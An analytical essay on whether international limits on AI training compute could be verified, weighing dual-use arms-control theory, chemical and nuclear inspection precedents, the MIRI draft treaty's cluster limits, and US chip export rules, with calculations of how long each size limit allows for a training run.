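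Owners are often not the users, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a register of owners would list the companies they rent from. Ownership can also be hard to determine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some data centres belong partly to developers or outside investors, often through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose. If a chip's schedule depended on how many owners it had, firms could make it look more widely owned by dividing their holdings among subsidiaries. Smuggled chips would not appear in the register at all. Epoch AI cites one estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024.

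If the test counted owners, the rules would also loosen when thousands of smaller buyers entered the market, even though the chips would then be harder to track. The rules would tighten as the largest companies bought a bigger share, because accelerators would look less widespread. The count is more useful for deciding whom inspectors should ask for records than for deciding how strictly a treaty should treat the chips.

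## Does heavy civilian use put AI compute beyond verification?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's guidelines, heavy civilian use is a reason to inspect a chemical less. Heavy use can also lead governments to refuse inspection, because inspecting a widely used industry may reveal far more than the treaty requires. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a theory of when this happens, and they expect it to happen with AI.

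Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have signed many arms control treaties, so dual use alone can't make arms control impossible. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe split dual use into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

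### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Distinguishability depends on how different the military and civilian versions of a technology look, how similar their development is, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable way, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carries, so a foreign intelligence service can identify one under construction. A laboratory that grows a pathogen for vaccine research looks much like one that grows it for a weapon. When the two are hard to tell apart, a violator can pass military work off as civilian, and other states have to look more closely to catch it.

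Integration affects how much that closer inspection reveals. Integration tends to be high when a technology has many uses and is cheap enough to spread. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes none. They may also discover weak points in the country's other military drones, how many drones the country could build in a war, and how the company designs its power systems. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, learn a lot about nuclear technology but very little about the host country's tanks.

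Vaynman had described the underlying trade-off in earlier work with Andrew Coe, which *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes. Transparency reassures a state that its rival is complying, but it can also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in an arms race or a war. In the newer theory, the severity of this trade-off depends partly on the technology.

| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
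|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone: few obstacles. Example: long-range rockets since 1970 | Detection problem: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Disclosure problem: states watch from a distance or restrict inspectors' access. Example: warships | Dead zone: states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them. Example: space technology since 1970 |

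States can usually work around one of these problems. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because spies and observers could tell warships from freighters. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside power plants, and governments let them in. In the dead zone, states need inspections because watching from a distance reveals too little, but those inspections would reveal too much.

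### Twenty-nine episodes of arms control

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. They split five of these into two periods each because the technologies' properties changed over time, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they wrote a case study, rated both properties as high or low, and judged how well the arms control outcome matched their prediction.

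| Zone | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate support | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection problem | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Disclosure problem | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

They coded early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive in both cases. They also coded airships, railcars and torpedoes as neutral because victorious powers imposed the limits on defeated countries, which makes the role of technology hard to isolate. No episode counted against the theory.

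The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved between zones. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites at the time, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

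In space technology, by contrast, civilian uses made arms control harder. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. By 1984, the Reagan administration was telling Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections would expose sensitive military and civilian information.

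The evidence for the dead zone is weaker than it looks from the totals. Vaynman and Volpe rated both the technologies and how well each episode fit their own theory, and only five episodes fall in that zone. They count one of these, motor vehicles, as strong support, although their results list no attempt to limit them. Perhaps nobody wanted such a treaty, and they coded hypersonic vehicles as neutral for a similar reason. The other four episodes are failed efforts to limit cyber weapons, drones and space weapons, and a biological weapons treaty that had no inspections and that the Soviet Union secretly violated. These cases justify pessimism about technologies in the dead zone, but they are too few to show that a verified treaty is impossible for them.

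### Why chemicals got inspectors anyway

Chemicals are the most relevant case for AI because they combine enormous civilian use with an intrusive treaty. Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix rates them low on distinguishability from 1850 to 2020. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, odourless liquids. Many commercial plants can make weapon ingredients with their existing equipment. Civilian integration is very high, and the industry produces $3–4 trillion of chemicals a year.

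Military integration of chemical weapons was low. In the First World War, armies gave poison gas to specially trained units, and they kept chemical weapons in a narrow role after that. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place chemicals among the technologies with a detection problem, outside the dead zone. An inspector searching for nerve agent would learn little about the rest of a country's forces.

The separation was never complete, since armed forces also use ordinary chemicals in fuel, explosives and advanced materials. Some governments worried that inspectors would see military sites unrelated to chemical weapons. The Convention therefore provides for managed access, which lets the host lock documents in a safe and cover sensitive equipment before inspectors enter.

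Companies were more reluctant than soldiers because they still worried about their trade secrets. The appendix gives two reasons why governments could persuade them to accept the final system. Domestic regulators already inspected chemical plants in many countries, and by the 1990s the technology was so mature that a competitor would learn little of value from a visit.

Vaynman and Volpe give biotechnology since 1953 the same ratings as chemicals: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, military integration is low and civilian integration is high. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone. Biotechnology companies depended on new research, guarded it closely and strongly opposed inspections, and later efforts to add inspections to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention failed.

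The ratings alone therefore don't determine where a mixed case belongs. Vaynman and Volpe had to study each negotiation to see whether military or commercial concerns mattered more, so the theory explains such cases better than it predicts them.

The comparison with AI isn't in the appendix, but it is discouraging for verification. Leading AI developers look more like biotechnology companies than like producers of phosgene. Their methods are new, valuable and easy to copy, and the developers lack the chemical industry's long experience of government inspectors. If commercial secrecy was enough to keep inspectors out of biotechnology, it could keep them out of AI even if armed forces had no interest in the technology.

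### The forecast for AI

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so an inspector would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart. But AI is likely to spread through the armed forces and the economy, so governments will fear that even a limited look at an algorithm could expose other weapons or products.

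One proposal is for states to govern behaviour instead of capability. The 1925 Geneva Protocol did this by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession, so it needed no factory inspectors. An AI equivalent might forbid automated attacks on hospitals while leaving training unrestricted.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the main drawback, that states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but much less so for a model that helps somebody start a pandemic. States must also establish who was responsible. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that the victim of a cyberattack often can't identify the attacker. Even on a battlefield, blame can take years to settle, as the reports of chloropicrin in Ukraine show.

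In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe still place AI in the dead zone. But they propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would join to win government business and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

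This would be a deliberate attempt to repeat what happened to rockets around 1970, when the military and civilian versions grew apart. It could help with a treaty on military AI, but it would do little for a treaty against dangerous models in general, because a company could train such a model on clearly labelled civilian hardware.

### Data centres are easier to inspect than algorithms

The forecast is about AI systems and their code, while a compute treaty would inspect buildings full of chips. Vaynman and Volpe's theory still covers chips, although they excluded components such as microprocessors from their data because a component is not a weapon in itself. Their appendix includes a quick coding of some excluded technologies, which rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

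The appendix also warns against treating such cases as evidence for the theory. States have had little to gain from limiting semiconductors, so the absence of a treaty is weak evidence about whether they could verify one.

Hickey applies the theory to each stage of AI development and finds compute the most promising input. He rates its distinguishability as low to medium, against low for data and very low for algorithms. Training a leading model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites and other sensors may detect it. Hickey also expects battlefield systems to use older chips, because armed forces often value durability and security more than speed. But he concedes that military research and intelligence analysis could run on ordinary commercial chips, and this is the kind of work most likely to happen in a large data centre.

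A limit on training would avoid part of the problem, because an inspector would have to establish the size of a training run but not whether its purpose was military or civilian. If a treaty banned all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a larger run would be a violation whether an army or a search engine company carried it out. This follows from Vaynman and Volpe's definition of distinguishability, though they do not make the point themselves. The advantage would disappear if the treaty allowed large runs for some purposes, such as medicine, and banned them for others.

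In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article that came out of an April 2026 research workshop at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that dual use is harder to handle for AI than for chemicals. They contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a GPU cluster that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some past inspection systems never required.

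Many scheduled chemicals have large civilian markets, so the contrast with AI compute is less sharp than the example of sarin suggests. A laboratory test can still settle whether a plant holds undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Whether someone exceeded a FLOP limit would also be a factual question, but the answer would be a much rougher guide to danger.

Staffing could make the disclosure problem worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. The people best able to understand a training cluster are therefore the ones its owner's competitors would most like to hire. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years in the job, so an AI inspectorate with the same rule would regularly lose staff who had seen inside several rival companies.

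### The nuclear comparison

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic. He considers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips with built-in verification features. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame.

Nuclear inspectors have worked close to highly sensitive equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Under the New START treaty, the host opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs for AI would be similar to or lower than those for nuclear materials if the rules covered only very large training runs in data centres.

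He also stresses that the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first inspected only research and experimental reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities. In 1991, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme in buildings next to sites the agency was inspecting. Governments then agreed to give inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites. Baker counts no known major failures in the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification.

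Baker's argument depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can later expand. He acknowledges in an appendix that it is unclear whether AI inspections can protect intellectual property as well as nuclear ones do. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can detect at a distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

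*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm, such as the neutron readings that told one type of Soviet missile from another. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty on what models can do, but a weaker one to a treaty on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

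Vaynman and Volpe's theory suggests a more serious problem with the comparison. They argue that governments accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear technology is isolated from most other activity. When West Germany discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, its officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no security concerns beyond the nuclear programme. A large data centre may hold the work of thousands of customers in unrelated industries, so an AI inspection would have to hide almost everything the chips do from the inspectors, rather than only a warhead as in nuclear inspections.

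Baker therefore disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe less than it appears, because he does not claim that governments would accept ordinary inspections of data centres, and they do not consider verification that keeps the work secret. Their remaining disagreement depends on technology that is unfinished. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker co-wrote, found in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the necessary tools did not exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

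### When better monitoring means better spying

Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) places large training clusters between missile silos, which are easy to verify, and biotechnology, which is not. The clusters are easy to find, but a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

He tests the idea on an imagined agreement between the United States and China, under which each side would declare any training run above a set size before starting it. To check compliance, an inspector might want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security work.

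Better technology doesn't necessarily help. Even if each site released only a brief summary of its chip use, a series of summaries could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine the summaries and records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and a rival could store the data until it had better AI to analyse it.

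Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears spying releases less data, so its rival is less certain that the government is complying. The rival then demands more access, which makes the spying problem worse. Domestic opponents of the treaty can use each remaining doubt to argue for still stricter checks.

Deciding how much doubt to accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

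Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what leaves the site. He considers this unproven against a hostile government. The bargain also assumes that both sides value early warning. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring.

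### Can a check prove compliance without exposing the work?

For smaller sites, counting chips may be enough. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 116 days at full speed to exceed it. If the site opened two months ago and has no part in a run elsewhere, an inspector can clear it without knowing anything about its customers. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit in about 28 hours, so an inspector can learn almost nothing from a count and needs evidence of what the chips have been used for.

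The disclosure problem is therefore worst at the largest sites, where developers also do some of their most valuable work. If a device could confirm that no run had passed the limit without revealing anything else, heavy civilian use would matter much less, because inspecting a data centre would expose none of its customers' secrets, however many customers it had. Without such a device, verification depends on how much governments and companies are prepared to reveal, as it did for chemicals and biotechnology.

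Military use could then be decisive. Chemical inspections were tolerable partly because chemical weapons had a narrow role in the armed forces. If an army ran its logistics, intelligence analysis and weapons research on the same clouds used to train commercial models, a search for forbidden training could expose all of that work. Daley says only that military and commercial work "may" share clusters, and there are no public figures on how much they do.

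Governments could move military work to separate data centres, which would make commercial sites easier to open to inspectors. But if the treaty exempted the military sites, a government could carry out forbidden training there. The classified cluster in the earlier exercise could finish such a run in under five days. The treaty would therefore still need some check on the military sites, perhaps a limit on their number of chips. A limit low enough to prevent the forbidden run might also prevent much of the military work they were built for.

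## Where have proposals and rules drawn the line?

Proposals and export rules have set size limits for AI hardware that range from 16 H100-equivalents to about 500,000. One calculation puts them on a common scale:

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 50% utilisation is realistic for a large training run. At that rate, 16 H100s need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 1,000 need about 23 days. The earlier exercise with six items assumed full speed, so its times are half as long for the same hardware. These times are how long inspectors would have to notice a forbidden run by somebody who stayed within a given limit.

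### The 16-chip limit

The lowest limit, 16 H100-equivalents, comes from the November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Each member country would have 120 days to move every cluster above that size into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor how operators used the chips. Each country would also update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips. Smaller clusters could stay where they were without monitoring, as long as their owners did not link them together or move them around to avoid detection.

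The draft also sets limits on training:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, including all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

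An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need four years to pass the ban threshold of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate one week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. On either assumption, the cluster's owner could easily do a run that ought to be reported, but could reach the banned level only by keeping the same run going for years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls two years "unprecedentedly long" and says somebody might detect such a run.

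The definition of a cluster partly addresses the overlap between gaming cards and data-centre chips. Chips count together if they share a location, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work jointly on a task. A cluster also exceeds the limit if it has more memory than 16 H100s, even if it is slower than they are. If only speed counted, an owner could keep more than 100 of Nvidia's H20 chips unmonitored, but the memory test reduces that to 13. A gamer would need almost 50 RTX 4090 cards to reach the limit.

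Scher and colleagues weighed competing considerations in choosing a limit of 16 chips. They think training on so few chips poses minimal risk, as long as the treaty also bans research into better algorithms. They also want to leave hobbyists alone, and very few individuals own $500,000 worth of chips. But they think sites with fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. They expect inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and the draft allows for lowering it to eight.

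This limit therefore reflects danger much more than commercial use. The draft spares households but not small businesses. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips counts as 20 H100-equivalents, so a firm that owned one would have to move it to a declared facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be very burdensome, because companies already rent computing in the cloud.

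In the MIRI draft, commercial use has more influence on what operators may do with monitored chips than on whether the chips are inspected. Operators could go on running existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but inspections would continue. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a large market can reduce the number of inspections.

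### Is the limit far too low?

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. MIRI does not think those models pose the danger the treaty is meant to prevent, but it sets the limit below them because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic system would need. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

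The low figure also allows for delay. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect in one to two years, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. After two years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is close to the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

The research ban is meant to stop that decline once the treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues say that without the ban, the size of cluster that needs monitoring would also shrink threefold a year. The limit would fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. The 16-chip limit is therefore hard to adopt without the restrictions on research, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge are controversial.

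Some online commenters on the draft thought the limit was far too low. One pointed out that the largest training runs take around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform. This commenter suggested allowing 64 chips, which would need about 50 years to match such a run even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

The two sides are trying to prevent different things. Sixty-four H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year, so the higher limit would let a violator who is willing to wait complete a run that the draft bans. That matters only if 10²⁴ is the right place for the ban. The reader argued that much larger runs have not caused a catastrophe. This is good evidence about those models, but weaker evidence about what the same compute could produce with later methods.

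Another commenter expected politicians to reject 10²⁴ because it is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. These ratios understate the difference in strictness, because those laws attach reporting and safety duties to their thresholds, while the draft attaches a ban. The same commenter suspected that legislators had based their figures on political feasibility rather than safety analysis.

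A third objection was that even a low limit might be useless. If somebody could build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 running at full speed can do in about 28 hours, no limit on clusters would help. MIRI admits that its figure is a gamble on how much can be done with existing algorithms and data.

### Stricter rules for chip-making tools

The MIRI draft restricts chip sales less than it restricts owning chips in large numbers. Sales between member countries would have a presumption of approval, although the technical body would track every chip. Transfers of chip-making equipment would have no such presumption, and each would need the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor chip-making equipment.

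Scher and colleagues reason that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for much longer. They worry that a country might join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave. Imported lithography machines could keep that country supplied with chips for many years, whereas a shipment of chips would give it a short-term advantage.

Supervising lithography machines more strictly than chips reverses the usual order in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where precursors further from the finished weapon tend to be on lighter schedules. But it fits the Convention's trade criterion. Closely supervising millions of chips would disturb a great deal of commerce, while sales of the most advanced lithography machines are so rare that supervising each one just as closely would disturb little. Danger and trade both favor strict supervision of these machines, as they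 do for sarin.

The draft's most lenient category also exists because of trade. It would let advanced chips that are not for AI, such as phone processors, move between member countries without restriction, even though some are made on the same production lines as AI chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell the two apart, because current AI chips have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

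### The "pause button" paper

Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose plan for a "Compute Pause Button" borrows the OPCW's declarations and inspections, are less definite about numbers. They mention a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run and a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, both common figures in regulatory proposals.

These two figures are poorly matched. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 H100s, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.3 days, so an operator just below the cluster threshold could break the training limit in about that time. Making that run take four years, as the MIRI draft does for its own ban, would require a cluster threshold of 160 H100s, which is 625 times lower. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the figures as examples of triggers for scrutiny, and their proposal does not depend on cluster size alone because it would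 also build limits into the chips.

Their paper has a three-tier list that looks like a set of schedules. It covers the inputs to chipmaking:

- Tier 1 contains core manufacturing and design tools, such as lithography machines and chip-design software.
- Tier 2 contains components and consumables, such as the patterned masks used in lithography, very pure gases and high-purity quartz.
- Tier 3 contains equipment for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished accelerator.

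The tiers resemble the Convention only superficially. They group items by their role in manufacturing, not by how dangerous they are or how widely companies trade them. The paper describes the same declarations, transfer records and audits for all tiers.

Commercial use matters more in the paper's proposal for production quotas. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest something similar for high-performance chips. Commercial use would then help determine how many chips are made, whereas under the Convention it helps determine the level of monitoring.

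Legitimate need is much harder to estimate for chips than for drugs. Health officials can estimate how many patients will need morphine next year. For chips, the main evidence of need would be what customers in a fast-growing market said they wanted to buy. If officials accepted those requests, the quota would restrict very little. Otherwise, they would have to decide for themselves which customers' plans were legitimate.

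### A small-order exemption in American law

Governments have more experience with size limits in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions.

Buyers based in 18 allied countries could generally import chips without a licence. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would normally get none. Everywhere else, the duties depended on quantity:

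| Quantity in H100-equivalents | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1,700 per buyer per year | No licence; the buyer certifies that it is within the limit |
| Larger orders | A licence, within a national total of about 50,000 through 2027 |
| Up to about 320,000 per company in each country by 2027 | Approved status, after a review of the company's security |

The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores 15,824, and the small-order limit was 26.9 million.

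The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the exempt quantities were well below what the most advanced models required. The exemption thus reflected both trade and danger, and came closer to the Convention's test than anything in the MIRI draft.

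The danger of the American exemption for 1,700 H100s depends on which models one fears. At 50% utilisation, that many chips would need 3.7 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the exemption was fairly safe for keeping small buyers away from the frontier. But they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four and a half months, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. The exempt quantity was more than 100 times the MIRI limit.

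The allowance renewed each calendar year, so a company could also have bought 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. Those 3,400 chips could have completed 10²⁵ FLOP in 68 days. Small orders did not count towards the national cap, so thirty companies in one country could each have bought 1,700 chips and together held 51,000, more than the cap.

The bureau took some precautions. The exemption covered only direct exports to the chips' owner, so it excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country. Exporters had to send the bureau each buyer's certificate within 30 days and report shipments above about 200 H100-equivalents. Officials could have used these records to notice 30 new companies placing identical orders, although the exemption's quantity limit would not have stopped those orders.

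The rule treated gaming cards separately. Its main speed threshold for a controlled chip was about 0.3 H100-equivalents, which the fastest gaming cards exceed. But a chip could go to most of the world without a licence if its maker had not designed or marketed it for data centres. This exemption protects a mass market because it is based on intended use, which a speed threshold does not measure. It also gives manufacturers some control over which chips are exempt, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a data centre.

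### Safety and national advantage

An export rule is an imperfect model for a treaty because the exporting country writes it partly for its own benefit. The text of the diffusion rule explicitly stated that national security required the United States to maintain technological leadership in AI, and the White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". American companies with the highest approved status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A foreign government could double its country's limit to 100,000 chips by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with Washington's.

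Some of these conditions also served safety. The bureau thought sending advanced models or chips abroad always increased the risk of theft, even when the buyer was in an allied country. Keeping large clusters at home would reduce that risk and preserve an American lead.

The allowance for approved companies rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, because the bureau wanted it to stay roughly a year behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. With the 2027 allowance, an approved company could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. A limit that rises with the most advanced models preserves a lead over competitors, but it does not keep any particular dangerous ability out of reach.

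Industry objected to the whole approach. Defense One (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach" and said it would stifle innovation. A White House official replied that the United States was only six to 18 months ahead of China in AI models and that "every minute counts". The dispute was partly about the cost of controlling a widely traded product, as it had been for chemical companies in the 1980s. But chipmakers, unlike the chemical companies, faced restrictions on whom they could sell to, which could cost them far more than inspections.

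The exemption was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

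In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that officials would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, subject to security requirements. A year earlier, Chinese buyers had faced a presumption of denial. The H200, which is about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, was no less useful for training a dangerous model after the change than before it.

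### The March 2026 draft

The promised replacement got as far as a draft. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that it would require American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators. The duties would have increased with the size of the order. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, a trade-press account, described three levels:

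- Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would go through a faster approval process.
- Medium-sized orders would need clearance before the buyer could even apply for a licence. The buyer would have to disclose its business activities and might have to accept inspections by American officials.
- Clusters of around 200,000 chips would face the heaviest conditions.

The first two levels resemble the Convention's schedules more than the diffusion rule did, because larger orders could lead to on-site inspections as well as more paperwork. If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the figure used earlier for this generation of chips, 1,000 of them could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in nine days and a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about three months. The lightest level would therefore have allowed slightly more than the diffusion rule's exemption, but it would have required an approval process rather than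 only a certificate.

The conditions for the largest orders had less to do with danger. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), citing Reuters, said that foreign governments might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security assurances to obtain 200,000 chips or more. Security assurances could make a cluster harder to misuse or steal from, but investment in American data centres would not make a cluster in another country safer.

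The draft proposed new limits on foreign buyers. The Commerce Department sent it to other agencies for review in late February and withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. An American official told Freifeld that it "was always a draft and remains a draft". Three days later, the department launched a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the programme and the draft as separate but parallel initiatives.

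### Renting instead of buying

Limits on chip orders don't cover customers who rent chips. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 H100s for 23 days, or about 555,000 chip-hours, and a customer can buy those hours from a cloud company. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres this way, without importing them.

The diffusion rule covered part of this gap. Buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent companies from outside that group enough computing power to train the most advanced models. A US rule that addresses renting more directly took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a second Morrison Foerster summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

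Under this rule, a chip's treatment depends on the data centre's customers. Two identical clusters in Malaysia could face different requirements because one rents to a Chinese developer and the other to a Japanese bank. This approach is closer to the general purpose criterion than a limit on chip speed is, because it considers who will use the chips. But nationality is a crude substitute for purpose. The rule could cover a Chinese online shop as well as a Chinese weapons laboratory, and it would not cover a dangerous developer from another country.

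The rule also shows why a treaty could not simply copy the Convention's lightest schedule, which requires declarations from companies that produce a chemical but not from those that use it. The equivalent for AI compute would track chipmakers and data-centre owners but not their tenants, who include some of the leading AI developers.

### What each limit tolerates

The table compares the size limits at 50% utilisation, with a GB300 counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The comparison assumes that all the chips work on one run, which would be difficult if they had several owners. The last column is a judgement based on the reasons in each document.

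| Limit | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | What it mainly weighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: unmonitored cluster | 16 | 4 years | 400 years | Danger |
| Diffusion rule: small orders | 1,700 | 2 weeks | 3.7 years | Danger and trade |
| March 2026 draft: lightest level | 2,500 | 9 days | 2.5 years | Probably danger and trade |
| Diffusion rule: national total | 50,000 | 11 hours | 46 days | Danger and national advantage |
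| "Pause button" paper: example cluster threshold | 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Danger |
| Diffusion rule: approved company in 2027 | 320,000 | 2 hours | 1 week | Danger and national advantage |
| March 2026 draft: heaviest level | 500,000 | 1 hour | 5 days | National advantage and security |

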